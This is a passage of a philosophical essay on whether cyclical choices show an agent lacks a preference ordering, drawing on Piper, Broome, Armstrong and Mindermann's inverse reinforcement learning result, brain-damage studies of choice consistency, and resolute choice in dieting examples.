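This fits all three of his preferences and seems to describe Maurice well. But splitting options removes a cycle even when it doesn't describe the agent accurately. In Cyril's three choices, we can replace F with "F when the alternative was G" and "F when the alternative was H", and do the same for G and H. This gives six options, each appearing in only one choice. Transitivity applies only when two comparisons share an option, so these choices can't violate it.

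We could split the options by date instead. When critics object that tastes may change, Davidson and colleagues answer that x at t₁ is a different alternative from x at t₂. The apparent cycle becomes x₁ ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x₂, which is consistent with transitivity. They offer this in defence of transitivity, but the same reply works for every possible cycle, so no cycle could count as evidence against the axiom.

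An interpreter can also explain an apparent cycle by looking at the properties of the options. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, Piper describes Gertrude, who prefers chocolate ice cream for its sweetness, vanilla for its taste and coffee for its texture, and so appears to rank the three flavours in a circle. She never changes her mind about these preferences. Piper says that her ranking only seems cyclical because she has not ranked sweetness, taste and texture against each other. This is plausible, but it explains the apparent cycle by the lack of a ranking that Gertrude needs, so it does not help to show that she has an ordering of the flavours.

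Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Taking the last apple is ruder than taking one of several pieces of fruit, and it is reasonable to care about rudeness, so these are different options. If the only difference is that F lay on the left of the table at t1 and on the right at t3, most of us would see no reason to care, so F is the same option both times and Cyril's choices still form a cycle.

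This gives transitivity some content again, but the interpreter now has to judge what is worth caring about. If it is reasonable for Maurice to mind looking like a coward to himself, the rule lets us split "staying at home" into two options, and he has an ordering. Otherwise, his preferences are cyclical. Two interpreters could agree on everything Maurice does and feels, and still disagree about whether his preferences are cyclical, because one admires courage and the other thinks it is vanity.

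Broome would say that the interpreter does not decide what it is rational to prefer, and can be wrong about it. He accepts that the rule makes substantive claims about reasons. He thinks nobody can keep transitivity as a real requirement while holding, as followers of David Hume tend to, that reason does not constrain which things to prefer. This may be right about rationality, but it is less satisfactory for finding out what someone prefers, because people care about things they have no good reason to care about. If a man is superstitious about taking fruit from the left, a rule that merges options differing only in the fruit's position will misdescribe his preference.

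We could avoid relying on the interpreter's values by treating options as distinct whenever the agent cares about the difference. But as Beck objected to Thoma, this requires information about the agent's motives, which we can't get directly from choices. Maurice can never choose between staying at home having turned down Rome and staying at home having turned down the Alps, because the two outcomes belong to different sets of options. And if we treat the cycle itself as proof that he cares about the difference, we can again explain away every cycle.

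A similar dispute concerns choices under risk, where theorists defend expected utility theory by redescribing outcomes to include things like regret. Schwarz would keep the theory's simple rule and constrain the utility function, which would limit what an agent can care about. Mongin and Baccelli (2020) discuss the same strategy in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, and Schwarz quotes them as calling it "utterly unpractical" for models of regret. An economist who builds such constraints into the model can at least test it, because some choices will then be incompatible with it, but someone still has to decide which constraints to use.

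### One policy, many preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a formal version of the problem. They study inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which a computer program infers what people want from what they do. These methods usually assume that people pursue their goals well, apart from random errors. Real people also have systematic biases, so the program has to infer both their goals and their biases from the same observations.

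The first unknown is a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation. The second is a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and irrationality. A pair (p, R) fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that the planner produces π when given R. For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner that makes them fit, because a planner can ignore R and output π.

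Take Cyril's policy as an example. The table shows three ways of assigning rewards to his options.

| Offered | He takes | Reward R | Negative reward −R | Zero reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F or G | F | F: 1, G: 0 | F: −1, G: 0 | F: 0, G: 0 |
| G or H | G | G: 1, H: 0 | G: −1, H: 0 | G: 0, H: 0 |
| H or F | H | H: 1, F: 0 | H: −1, F: 0 | H: 0, F: 0 |

An agent that always takes the action with the highest reward R makes the same choices as Cyril and is perfectly rational. An agent whose reward is −R, and that always takes the action with the lowest reward, also makes these choices, but gets the worst possible result by its own standard every time. A third agent wants nothing, and its planner produces these three choices whatever the reward is. We therefore can't tell from the record whether an agent always gets what it wants, never does, or wants nothing.

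F earns 1 in the top row and 0 in the bottom row, so its reward depends on the situation in which it is taken. This is the same trick as splitting Cyril's three options into six. If we instead require each option to have one value wherever it appears, neither a maximiser nor a minimiser could produce the cycle, though the agent without a reward still could. But if someone always chooses in line with F ≻ G ≻ H, her choices fit both a maximiser with values 3, 2 and 1 and a minimiser with values −3, −2 and −1. So with this requirement we can detect cycles, but we still can't tell whether a consistent chooser likes what she chooses.

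More observations don't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, so Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether that would work here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If a planner and reward fit the policy, running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no such pair can have a much shorter description than the policy itself. The three strange agents need only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be.

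Favouring simpler explanations does rule out some, such as one on which Cyril has an elaborate secret plan that happens to require these three choices. But it can't distinguish a reward from its negative. If a planner and a reward fit someone's behaviour, the pair with both signs reversed fits it too, and its description is almost as short. Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem.

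They also conjecture that the sensible explanation of a human being is more complex than the three strange ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. Their best argument is that a sensible explanation has to include how irrational the person is in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay for goods, and this bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People's judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions. The explanation would have to include all of this in addition to the policy. The theorem itself depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the right answer was the shortest. But designing such a language would require already knowing the right answer.

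Looking inside the agent can sometimes help. In an example from their appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a very strong hand, although Bob is betting confidently. She may want his money and think that her cards will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. These opposite aims lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when those chances are high or when they are low. But this works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, and we would also need to know what their counterparts in a human brain represent.

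People infer each other's preferences all the time and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions because observation alone can't supply them. Later researchers have mostly asked how much one has to assume. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's planning from data, assuming either that people are close to rational or that the reward is known for some tasks. In simulations, learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the approximations it required reduced accuracy by more than the learning improved it. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2023) worked out mathematically how far an agent can depart from an assumed model of its planning before we infer the wrong reward, but neither their result nor Shah's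 removes the need for assumptions.

So to know whether Cyril has an ordering, an observer has to decide how readily his ranking may change and which differences between options may count, and she can't settle either question from his choices. Piper looks for the missing limit in the chooser's mind, specifically in whether he applies the idea of "ranking higher" in the same way over time and remembers how his current options relate to those he ranked earlier.

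## Minimal psychological consistency

For Piper, a series of choices expresses preferences only if something in the chooser's mind connects them. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* sets two conditions for anyone who chooses consciously and intentionally among three options, two at a time:

- (a) She can form the idea of one thing's ranking above another, and she applies it consistently through the whole series of comparisons.
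- (b) She remembers how the two options she is now comparing stand to the third.

Someone who meets both conditions is minimally psychologically consistent, and Piper argues that such a person's rankings will therefore be transitive. Unlike the axioms of decision theory, these conditions link one moment to the next, so a chooser who starts afresh each time doesn't meet them. A charitable interpreter can say that Cyril chooses this way.

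### Four choosers

Piper tests the conditions on four imaginary people. Each chooses F over G at time t1 and G over H at t2, and then has to choose between F and H at t3.

| Chooser | Has the idea of ranking higher (a) | Remembers the earlier rankings (b) | At t3 | Piper's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winifred | Yes | Yes | Concludes that F ranks above H | She has a transitive ranking |
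| Rex | Yes | No | Takes H over F | He has ranked nothing |
| Wallace | No | Yes | Has no ranking to go by | He prefers nothing until he forms the idea |
| Horace | Observers assume so | Observers assume so | Observers expect him to take F | He has a genuine preference, if they are right |

Winifred can rank F above H without weighing them from scratch, because she knows that she put F above G and G above H, and she understands what ranking higher means. As *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* puts it, her memory of the earlier rankings "in effect establishes her third". F keeps its high rank through all three trials, so it is a long-term priority in Piper's sense, even though it lasts only a short time.

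Rex understands ranking as well as Winifred does, but at t3 he has forgotten what he did before. Piper works out what follows from his three choices if ranking higher is transitive. G over H and H over F give G over F. H over F and F over G give H over G. F over G and G over H give F over H. Every option now ranks above every other, so none ranks above the rest in any useful sense, and H both is and is not superior to F. Piper concludes that Rex hasn't ranked the options at all. (Volume II turns this argument into a formal proof.)

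But Rex has forgotten the premises, so he can't draw these conclusions himself. Only someone who has kept a record of his choices can. Piper comes close to granting this in a footnote in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. If Winifred forgot her earlier rankings, Piper writes, she would be free to apply the idea of ranking higher to each pair separately. The inconsistency would then come from our description, if we insisted that she was intentionally ranking all three. The same seems true of Rex. He has made three comparisons that are each intelligible but don't form a single ranking.

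Wallace has the opposite problem. He remembers every comparison but lacks the concept of ranking higher. Piper asks how he could acquire it. He can't learn it from his choice of F over G, since he would already need the concept to see the choice as an example of it. Adding his choice of G over H doesn't help much, because he needs to see an option win repeatedly before he can generalise, and none has yet won twice. Piper infers that he can form the concept only if he is already minimally psychologically consistent.

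The example of Horace shows what observers normally take for granted. When he chooses F over G and then G over H, we assume he remembers that G lost only to F, and that F is still his favourite even though it wasn't on offer the second time. We don't suppose that G has moved from the bottom of his ranking to the top. According to *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, these commonsense assumptions make his preferences look consistent, but the notation of decision theory leaves them out. Piper thinks the assumptions are correct and that Horace is following a rule that stays the same over time. We have good grounds for assuming this about most people, but an observer would need to find out whether it is true of an unfamiliar kind of chooser.

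### A mark in the choices

An observer can't see whether someone meets (a) and (b), but *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* treats choosing the same option in at least two comparisons as a sign that they do. Winifred shows this sign if she chooses F over G and then F over H. She can't show it if her choices form a cycle, because she then chooses F, G and H once each.

If an agent chooses once between each pair of three options, with no ties, its choices have this mark exactly when they are transitive. Each option appears in two comparisons, so it can win twice, once or never, and there are three wins in total.

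- If some option wins twice, put it first. The remaining comparison settles the order of the other two, so the choices fit an ordering.
- If no option wins twice, each wins exactly once. Say that F beats G. Then F must lose to H, or it would have two wins. H now has its one win, so it must lose to G. This gives F over G, G over H and H over F, which is a cycle.

Piper goes further and holds that taking one option in two comparisons implies that the chooser has consistently applied the idea of a most preferred option. The proof does not support this. Someone who tosses a coin for each pair will usually take one option in two comparisons too, without applying any such idea.

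The mark also stops working when there is a fourth option, K. Suppose that an agent takes F over each of the others, but takes G over H, H over K and K over G. We can look at her choices three options at a time:

| Options | Her choices | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F, G, H | F over G, F over H, G over H | Ordering: F, G, H |
| F, H, K | F over H, F over K, H over K | Ordering: F, H, K |
| F, G, K | F over G, F over K, K over G | Ordering: F, K, G |
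| G, H, K | G over H, H over K, K over G | Cycle |

F wins three times, so her choices have the mark, but she has no ordering of all four options. Any choices among four options will have the mark, because there are six comparisons, and if no option won more than once there could be at most four wins. All 64 possible patterns of choice have the mark, but only 24 fit an ordering.

Piper claims only that a minimally consistent agent will have "at least one" transitive ranking, not that it will rank all its options in a single order. The agent in the table has three transitive rankings, but anyone who chooses between every pair of four options has at least two. In a transitive set of three, one option beats both of the others, so an option with two wins is at the top of one such set, and an option with three wins is at the top of three. Even if we spread the six wins as evenly as possible over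 the four options, two options still get two wins each. Someone who made every choice by tossing a coin would therefore also have at least one transitive ranking.

F's three wins still let an observer predict that the agent will take F whenever it is on offer, but they don't help her predict what it will choose if F sells out. A better criterion would be that in every set of options, however small, one option beats all the rest. We could then find the agent's ordering by removing the overall winner, then the winner among those left, and so on. This criterion is equivalent to transitivity for any number of options, and G, H and K fail it because none of them beats the other two.

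Conditions (a) and (b) are stricter than the standard requires. If the agent in the table understands what it means for one option to rank above another, and remembers choosing G over H and H over K, she should conclude that G ranks above K. She does have more to remember than (b) mentions, since each comparison leaves out two options when there are four and eighteen when there are twenty.

### Whether the derivation is circular

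Winifred's conclusion follows from her earlier rankings only if ranking higher is transitive. The same is true of the extra rankings Piper derives for Rex. Piper seems to have made transitivity part of the idea and then removed it. Volume II comes close to saying so, since its formal version of (a) lists transitivity among the criteria a chooser must satisfy.

Piper doesn't regard this as a fault. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, transitivity is a conceptual truth: anyone who ranks F above G and G above H thereby ranks F above H. Similarly, if you know that Ann is older than Bea and Bea is older than Cleo, you can conclude that Ann is older than Cleo, and if you couldn't see this, we would doubt that you knew what "older" meant. This explains how someone gets from two facts to a third, and what has gone wrong if she doesn't, but it doesn't prove that being older is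 transitive. Piper finds essentially the same argument in Davidson and colleagues, though they rely on the idea of rational choice rather than ranking higher.

But ranking higher may be more like winning a football match than like being older. A team can beat a second team that beats a third, and still lose to the third. The canteen customer described earlier prefers whichever of two fruits wins on at least two of her three criteria. Even if she remembers every comparison and applies the same rule each time, her preferences will still form a cycle. If her rule counts as an idea of ranking higher, then (a) and (b) don't guarantee transitivity. If it doesn't count because it produces cycles, then meeting (a) already requires ranking things transitively, so the guarantee is trivial.

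Piper would probably say that it doesn't count, since Piper attributes Gertrude's ice-cream cycle to unranked criteria. But unlike Gertrude, the customer has a method for combining her criteria. Anyone who calls the method bad needs a reason that doesn't appeal to the meaning of "ranking higher".

So the argument can't persuade anyone who doubts that preferences have to be transitive. It works better as an explanation of how people who accept transitivity come to violate it, because it distinguishes forgetting from not understanding and can be tested. If people produce cycles because they forget, showing them their earlier choices should make the cycles disappear, whereas reminding the canteen customer should make no difference. In a passage quoted in Volume II, the statistician Leonard Savage says that when someone pointed out a cycle in his preferences, he felt as uncomfortable as if his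 beliefs were contradictory. He found it easy to reverse one of the three preferences, and when he looked at them together he thought at least one was "not a preference at all, at any rate not any more". This is what Piper's account predicts for someone who has just been reminded of their earlier choices. But Savage had made transitivity an axiom of his own theory, so he is not a typical case.

### From conclusion to choice

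After Winifred concludes that F ranks above H, she still has to take F. In Volume I, Piper says that the concept of a genuine preference will "constrain" a chooser to take the higher-ranked option. This could mean that the chooser cannot do otherwise, or that doing otherwise would break a rule. Piper must mean the second, because the same page compares cyclical choices to contradicting oneself in speech, which people often do.

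People also act against rankings that they understand and remember. A dieter who ranks fruit above cake may eat the cake. A guest may leave the best piece for someone else, and anyone can reach for the wrong bowl by mistake. Piper later imagines that Winifred takes H over F at t3 after all, and explains this as a failure to apply the concept consistently. If applying the concept includes acting on it, then (a) does guarantee the right choice, but only because the condition already includes that choice. This is also an odd account of the dieter, who regrets eating the cake because she correctly applies the idea of ranking higher when she eats it.

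It is simpler to add a further condition, that the agent usually chooses what she ranks higher. An observer who finds a cycle in her choices then has at least three possible explanations. The agent may have forgotten her earlier rankings, may lack a transitive concept of ranking higher, or may have failed to act on a consistent ranking.

### Infants and animals

Piper says that if Wallace never forms the idea of one thing ranking higher than another, we can't say that he prefers one thing to another. On this view, a baby who always turns towards the sweeter of two drinks may have no preference for it, and the same goes for a pigeon that always pecks the key that releases more grain. Most people would find this hard to accept, because we seem to understand what the baby prefers without asking whether she has any concepts.

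On Piper's account, a chooser may not need language to have a preference, because Volume II allows the objects of preference to be things as well as sentences. She doesn't need full insight into her preferences either, but she does have to experience them as hers. Volume II also describes a genuine preference as "rationally considered", in contrast to a sudden yen. An ape might meet these conditions, but a pigeon probably wouldn't.

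One could accept this and treat "genuine preference" as a technical term for what reflective adults have. Babies and pigeons would still have preferences in a weaker sense, such as Guala's dispositions. This distinction is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that an agent without the idea can't prefer anything at all.

The account of how Wallace learns the idea of ranking higher gives another reason to drop that claim. He has to be minimally consistent before he can form the idea, but minimal consistency is defined as including it. To avoid this circularity, Piper needs a simpler kind of consistency that comes first, in which Wallace keeps favouring the same thing without yet thinking of it as ranking higher. Babies and animals can do that. If so, Wallace learns the idea by noticing that his choices are already consistent, so the idea isn't what first makes them consistent.

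### Choices after brain damage

Condition (b) suggests that people with poor memories should choose less consistently. In *Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions*, Enkavi, Weber and colleagues (2017) studied 31 epilepsy patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that people need for remembering events. The comparison groups were 30 patients whose epilepsy arose outside the temporal lobe, where the hippocampus lies, and 30 healthy people. Each participant chose once between every pair of 20 candy bars, 190 choices in all, knowing that they would receive the bar they chose in one randomly picked trial.

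Twenty bars form 1,140 sets of three. On average, 6.07% of these sets (about 69) were cyclical for the patients with hippocampal damage, compared with 3.37% (about 38) for the other patients and 2.75% (about 31) for the healthy group. Someone choosing at random would produce about 285 cycles. When the same people had to say which of two numbers was larger, cycles averaged 1% or less in every group, but that task was so easy that the comparison is weak. Among 16 patients with available brain scans, those with more damage tended to have more cycles (a rank correlation of 0.68).

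Enkavi and colleagues checked whether forgetting earlier choices caused the extra cycles, and it seems not to have, so this result is weaker evidence for (b) than it looks. If people avoided cycles by remembering their earlier choices, cycles should have become rarer as the session went on and there was more to remember, but they didn't in any group. Cycles were more common when the three choices involved were further apart in the session, which may mean that people do use recent memories, or that their tastes drift a little. But this effect was no larger for the patients with hippocampal damage, so it doesn't explain why they had more cycles. The patients weren't careless either, since they took longer to choose than the others.

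Enkavi and colleagues propose instead that people use memories of bars they have eaten to work out how much they want one, and that damage to the hippocampus makes these estimates less reliable. In their simulations, when about 30% of the value a chooser computed was random error, she produced as many cycles as these patients. A healthy person who takes Snickers over Mars and Mars over Bounty then takes Snickers over Bounty because she expects to enjoy it more, not because she deduces that she should. People can reach a transitive choice by inference, as Winifred does, but apparently they don't usually do it that way.

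Damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain, has a similar effect. Activity there rises and falls with how much a person values what is on offer. Several studies had found that patients with this damage make cyclical choices more often, and some researchers wondered whether they could still choose by value. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) asked 13 such patients, 10 patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe and 20 healthy people to choose between artworks, brands of chocolate and gambles.

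In one part of the experiment, participants saw each pair of options once. Yu and colleagues ranked the options by how often a person chose them, and counted a choice as cyclical if it went against that ranking. The ventromedial patients made such choices 9.93% of the time and healthy people 5.71%. The patients with other frontal damage were almost as inconsistent, at 9.09%, so the effect may not be specific to this region. In the other part, participants faced each pair from a set of five options 15 times. Yu and colleagues tested whether a person's choices could all have come from transitive orderings, even if the ordering varied from one occasion to the next. In 39 tests, one for each patient and type of option, the ventromedial patients never significantly departed from this pattern. Four healthy participants did when choosing between gambles.

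Passing this test doesn't show that someone has a steady ranking, because a person who chose at random would pass it too. The percentages for individual patients are more informative. One patient took a favourite artwork over each of the other four at least 93% of the time, while another did so only 53% to 67% of the time, which is not far from chance. Yu and colleagues conclude that the damage makes people's values less stable but doesn't stop them from choosing by value. *Economic and social values in the brain*, a 2023 review of research on such patients, notes that effects on consistency are small or absent and that the patients still make decisions readily.

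Yu and colleagues also made it hard for participants to rely on memories of earlier choices. They mixed up the order of the pairs, swapped the sides the options appeared on, and held the two sessions about eight days apart on average. A patient who still chooses the same artwork more than nine times in ten probably isn't recalling an earlier choice. But Yu and colleagues leave open the possibility that the region helps people repeat choices they remember.

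Researchers have also studied whether choosing something changes how much we like it, and whether this depends on remembering the choice. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Typically, their rating of the chosen item rises and their rating of the rejected one falls. In 2001, Matthew Lieberman and colleagues reported the same change in patients with amnesia who had forgotten their choices, which suggested that a choice can shape later preferences even if the person doesn't remember it.

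That result has not held up well. Ratings are imprecise, so if someone rates two items equally and then chooses one, she probably liked it slightly better all along. Her next ratings are likely to reflect this even if her preferences haven't changed. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, a review of the method, points out that the ratings can diverge in this way even when people rate the items twice before choosing, with no choice to remember.

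In *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory*, Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment with 12 amnesic patients and used this reversed sequence as a control. The patients' ratings of holiday destinations moved apart a lot, but they moved further than in the control only for choices that the patients remembered. People without amnesia showed the same difference between remembered and forgotten choices. The patients identified 26.8% of their choices correctly, and guessing would have given 25%, so some of their "remembered" choices must have been lucky guesses. The result was the same when Chammat and colleagues counted only the correctly identified choices that patients also felt they remembered.

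Chammat and colleagues suggest that people use memories of their choices to keep their present values in line with their past actions. This is close to what Piper has in mind, and it is the best experimental support for (b). However, the evidence shows only that remembered choices can adjust preferences, not that people need to remember their choices in order to have consistent ones. Other researchers had reported similar changes in infants and capuchin monkeys, which would be a problem for Piper's view, but Chammat and colleagues doubt those results. The infants' final choice was blind, so it couldn't reveal what they liked, and the monkeys made ten further choices that may have influenced one another.

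People clearly do need memory to form new preferences. In the Iowa Gambling Test, a card game, players draw from several decks and gradually learn which ones pay best. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of brain damage studies, patients with hippocampal damage never came to prefer any deck, even with no delay between draws. They had to learn each deck's value during the game, whereas Enkavi's patients could rely on years of eating candy bars.

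So (b) seems to ask for more than consistent choice requires. Suppose someone likes one bar to degree 8, another to degree 6 and a third to degree 3, and always takes the one she likes more. Her choices will be transitive even if she forgets each one immediately, because the numbers are already in order. She doesn't need to think of one bar as ranking above another either, so the stored values make (a) unnecessary too. The evidence for this isn't conclusive. Enkavi's patients had memory problems of varying severity, and the study lacked detailed tests of how much each could remember. Giving the same 190 choices to someone with profound amnesia would be a better test.

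Piper could respond by reading (b) more broadly, so that a chooser "remembers" how the options compare as long as something in her preserves that information. Enkavi's results fit this version well, since the patients whose information was less reliable chose less consistently. But this version no longer requires recollection, so an agent with fixed values and no memory between choices would satisfy it. Alternatively, Piper could keep (b) as it stands and say that it is a requirement for ranking options intentionally, not for choosing consistently. Then no experiment on consistency could refute (b), but consistent choices would no longer be evidence that an agent meets it.

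## Lasting priorities and changes of mind

Someone whose values never changed could choose consistently without remembering anything, but everyone's values change. The canteen customer may want figs at noon and be tired of them by evening, and people sometimes abandon a career or religion they put first for decades. So an observer has to decide how long a ranking must last to count as the agent's own, and has to distinguish an agent who changed their mind from one who never had a settled ranking.

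### Agents who keep reordering

Piper's Clyde is the extreme case. He reorders all his priorities every time he chooses, but he never violates transitivity, because his ranking at each moment is transitive. If each new ranking is random, his choices will look like those of someone who decides by tossing a coin.

In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper argues that Clyde lacks the continuity a chooser needs. He remembers his earlier choices, since otherwise he would forget what ranking things involves. But he no longer cares about anything he cared about then, so he has no motive to recall his old rankings or compare them with his present one. He therefore can't recognise that his priorities have changed, or learn from his own choices what a steady preference is. Piper allows that he might have "volatile and transient preferences", but says he would not know it.

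Piper's argument is weak where it moves from having no motive to recall something to being unable to recall it. People often remember things without trying to, and Clyde could notice that yesterday's ranking differed from today's even if the fact bored him. Piper has a stronger argument about action, taken from the philosopher Edward McClennen. Suppose that Clyde finds two options equally acceptable and tosses a coin. By the time it lands, his decision to abide by the result is in the past, and he has no more reason to follow it than to toss again. He could change course even while reaching for one of the options. So a ranking or decision must last at least as long as the action it is supposed to explain, whether that is a few seconds to take a fig or several years to earn a medical degree.

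If Clyde's rankings last just long enough for him to pick up a piece of fruit, each one explains only one choice. Saying that he ranked F above G and G above H then adds nothing to saying that he took F when offered F or G, because his ranking will change before anyone can offer him G or H. By contrast, if Cyril changed his mind once, his first ranking explained two choices before he gave it up.

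Amos, another of Piper's characters, ranks his values in a cycle. He puts honesty above being entertaining, being entertaining above tact, and tact above honesty. An interpreter could again say that he changed his mind before the last choice. Piper objects that this makes changing one's character as easy as changing a jacket when the weather turns. Although the objection doesn't rule out a change of mind, it makes one less likely. Honesty affects many decisions, so if Amos had demoted it, he should also have started lying elsewhere. Most people who resemble Amos probably haven't changed at all. They are frank with their doctor, amusing at parties and tactful at funerals, and they will behave the same way next year.

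Piper takes a third case from a story by Théophile Gautier, in which Cleopatra has each night's lover killed in the morning. A man ranks highest for her at night if and only if he ranks lowest the next day. Piper complains in *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* that this cuts Cleopatra's love life off from the rest of her life, and that her feelings will go stale because they never get past the early stages of courtship. This is a fair criticism of how she lives but a poor reason to deny that she has preferences. By Piper's own test, a genuine preference follows a rule that holds across times, and Cleopatra follows one. She has no lasting preference for any particular man, but she consistently prefers a first night with someone new. After a few nights, any courtier could predict what would happen to the next suitor, whereas nobody could predict Clyde's next choice.

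### What makes it a change of mind

Several familiar cases lie between Clyde and someone who never changes.

| Agent | What reverses | What may last | How often |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A diner | She ranks food above a nap before lunch, and below it afterwards | Wanting to eat when hungry | Several times a day |
| A convert | He ranks success above prayer, then prayer above success | A wish to live rightly | Once |
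| A smoker | She ranks not smoking first in the morning, and a cigarette first by evening | A wish to quit, and a craving | Daily |
| Clyde | Everything | Nothing | At every choice |

Having a reason for the change is good evidence of a change of mind, but it isn't a requirement. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish changes that come from learning something new from changes in what a person fundamentally wants. If the canteen customer takes grapes because she hears that the figs have gone bad, her continuing wish to avoid illness explains the switch. The convert may be similar, if he always wanted to do what God asked and has only now come to believe that God exists. But tastes can also change without new information. Strohmaier and Messerli mention a child who wanted to be a firefighter and grows up preferring to be a tax accountant. We wouldn't say that he had no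 earlier preference just because he can't justify losing it.

A higher-level goal that persists is better evidence. The diner, for example, wants food at noon and not at two because she likes to eat when she is hungry. But we can always invent such a goal. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) discusses a general strategy of this kind, the "Unchanging Utility Solution", on which our values only seem to change because we have described the options too coarsely. We could even say that Clyde always wants to do whatever he feels like doing. That goal doesn't predict any of his choices, whereas the diner's goal predicts choices we haven't seen, such as her refusing a dish she has never tried if she has just had a large meal.

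How rarely an agent's preferences reverse matters less than it seems to. If we counted only rare reversals as changes of mind, the diner would look more like Clyde than like the convert. Her reversals are frequent, but they follow her meals, so an observer can allow for them. Rarity is more useful when the observer can't see a cause, because a ranking that has lasted a year has usually explained many choices.

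A real change of mind should also affect the agent's other preferences. In an example from Strohmaier and Messerli, Lane prefers Bowie to Britney and Britney to the Bee Gees. If she comes to prefer the Bee Gees to Bowie, she must change at least one of those two preferences, or her preferences will form a cycle. An observer who suspects that Lane has changed her mind can therefore ask her to compare Britney with each of the others again. If Lane gives the same two answers as before and still prefers the Bee Gees to Bowie, a single change of mind can't explain her answers.

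The smoker is harder to classify. Like Cleopatra, she reverses on a schedule, and an observer could predict both her resolution in the morning and her cigarette in the evening. Unlike Cleopatra, she regards one of the two rankings as not really hers. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a similar case, an unwilling addict who wants the drug but also wants this desire not to move him to act. The smoker prefers to smoke if "the agent's own" ranking is the one that predicts what she does in the evening, and prefers not to if it is the one she stands by when she thinks about her life as a whole. Either answer is defensible and neither implies that she has no preferences, but an observer couldn't establish the second just by counting the cigarettes she smokes.

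### Keeping to a plan

In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz concluded that people who plan their future spending and are free to reconsider will generally abandon the plan that first seemed best, even if they correctly foresaw their desires and means. They do so because of the way they discount the future. Suppose that someone divides the size of a reward by one plus the number of days she has to wait, and can have either 10 on day 10 or 15 on day 11. On day 0, she values the 10 at about 0.91 and the 15 at 1.25, so she plans to wait for the 15. On day 10, she values the 10 at 10 and the 15 at only 7.5, so she takes the 10.

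- On day 0, the smaller reward is worth 10/11, or about 0.9, and the larger one 15/12, or 1.25. She plans to wait for the larger.
- On day 10, the smaller reward is worth 10/1, or 10, and the larger one 15/2, or 7.5. She takes the smaller.

If she instead multiplied every reward by the same factor d for each day of waiting, she would compare 10 with 15d on both dates and keep to her plan. So a formula that never changes can make someone reverse her choice, and what looks like a change of mind may just result from getting closer to the reward.

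Piper's chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice* applies this problem to dieting. Dennis can follow his diet voluntarily (F), have his jaws wired shut (G) or break the diet (H). At t1 he prefers F to G, at t2 he prefers G to H, and at dinner, t3, he prefers H to F. These preferences form the same cycle as Cyril's, but here we have a good idea of what causes it, and Dennis would like to avoid it.

Dennis could have his jaws wired shut, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens. Strotz calls this precommitment. McClennen objects that it limits Dennis's freedom and wastes resources, since at both times he would rather have kept to the diet without the wiring. Dennis could also predict that he will fail and not start the diet, which McClennen calls sophisticated choice. McClennen's own proposal is resolute choice, in which Dennis treats dinner as the next step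 in carrying out his plan, not as a fresh decision. He drops the plan only if he learns something new or his circumstances change.

To show how this could benefit an agent at both times, Piper uses the example of another dieter, Irene, and assigns higher numbers to outcomes Irene ranks higher.

| | Sticks to the diet | Has her jaw wired | Abandons the diet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irene at t1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
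| Irene at t3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Sticking to the diet is better than wiring on both rankings, so Irene at t3 has reason to be glad that she was not wired at t1. Piper suggests that gratitude and relief will help her resist. But at t3 the dentist is no longer a threat and her jaw is free. If she considers only what lies ahead, she will compare 5 for eating with 3 for sticking to the diet, and she will eat. If gratitude is strong enough to stop her, it has changed these values, and she no longer prefers to abandon the diet.

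Piper therefore drops the appeal to costs and benefits. In Piper's example, Phoebe resolves to drive a sick friend to hospital. When the time comes, nothing has changed except that sending a limousine would be less costly overall. Piper says that Phoebe still has a reason to drive, because acting on her resolve preserves a unified and coherent self. In Piper's view, Phoebe must already be a unified self before she can like anything, so preserving that self isn't just one more thing she happens to like. The argument has some force against Clyde, who keeps to nothing at all, but much less against Phoebe. People break small resolutions every week and remain unified enough to regret it, so Phoebe's capacity to have preferences doesn't depend on whether she drives.

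Piper also thinks that being resolute and acting on a genuine preference are the same thing. To carry out a plan, Dennis has to rank it above the alternative that tempts him and remember how both compare with having his jaws wired. These are Piper's two conditions for minimal consistency. Dennis does seem to need both, but Piper adds that anyone who meets them is thereby disposed to keep to the plan. Here Piper overlooks the dieter who knowingly eats the cake.

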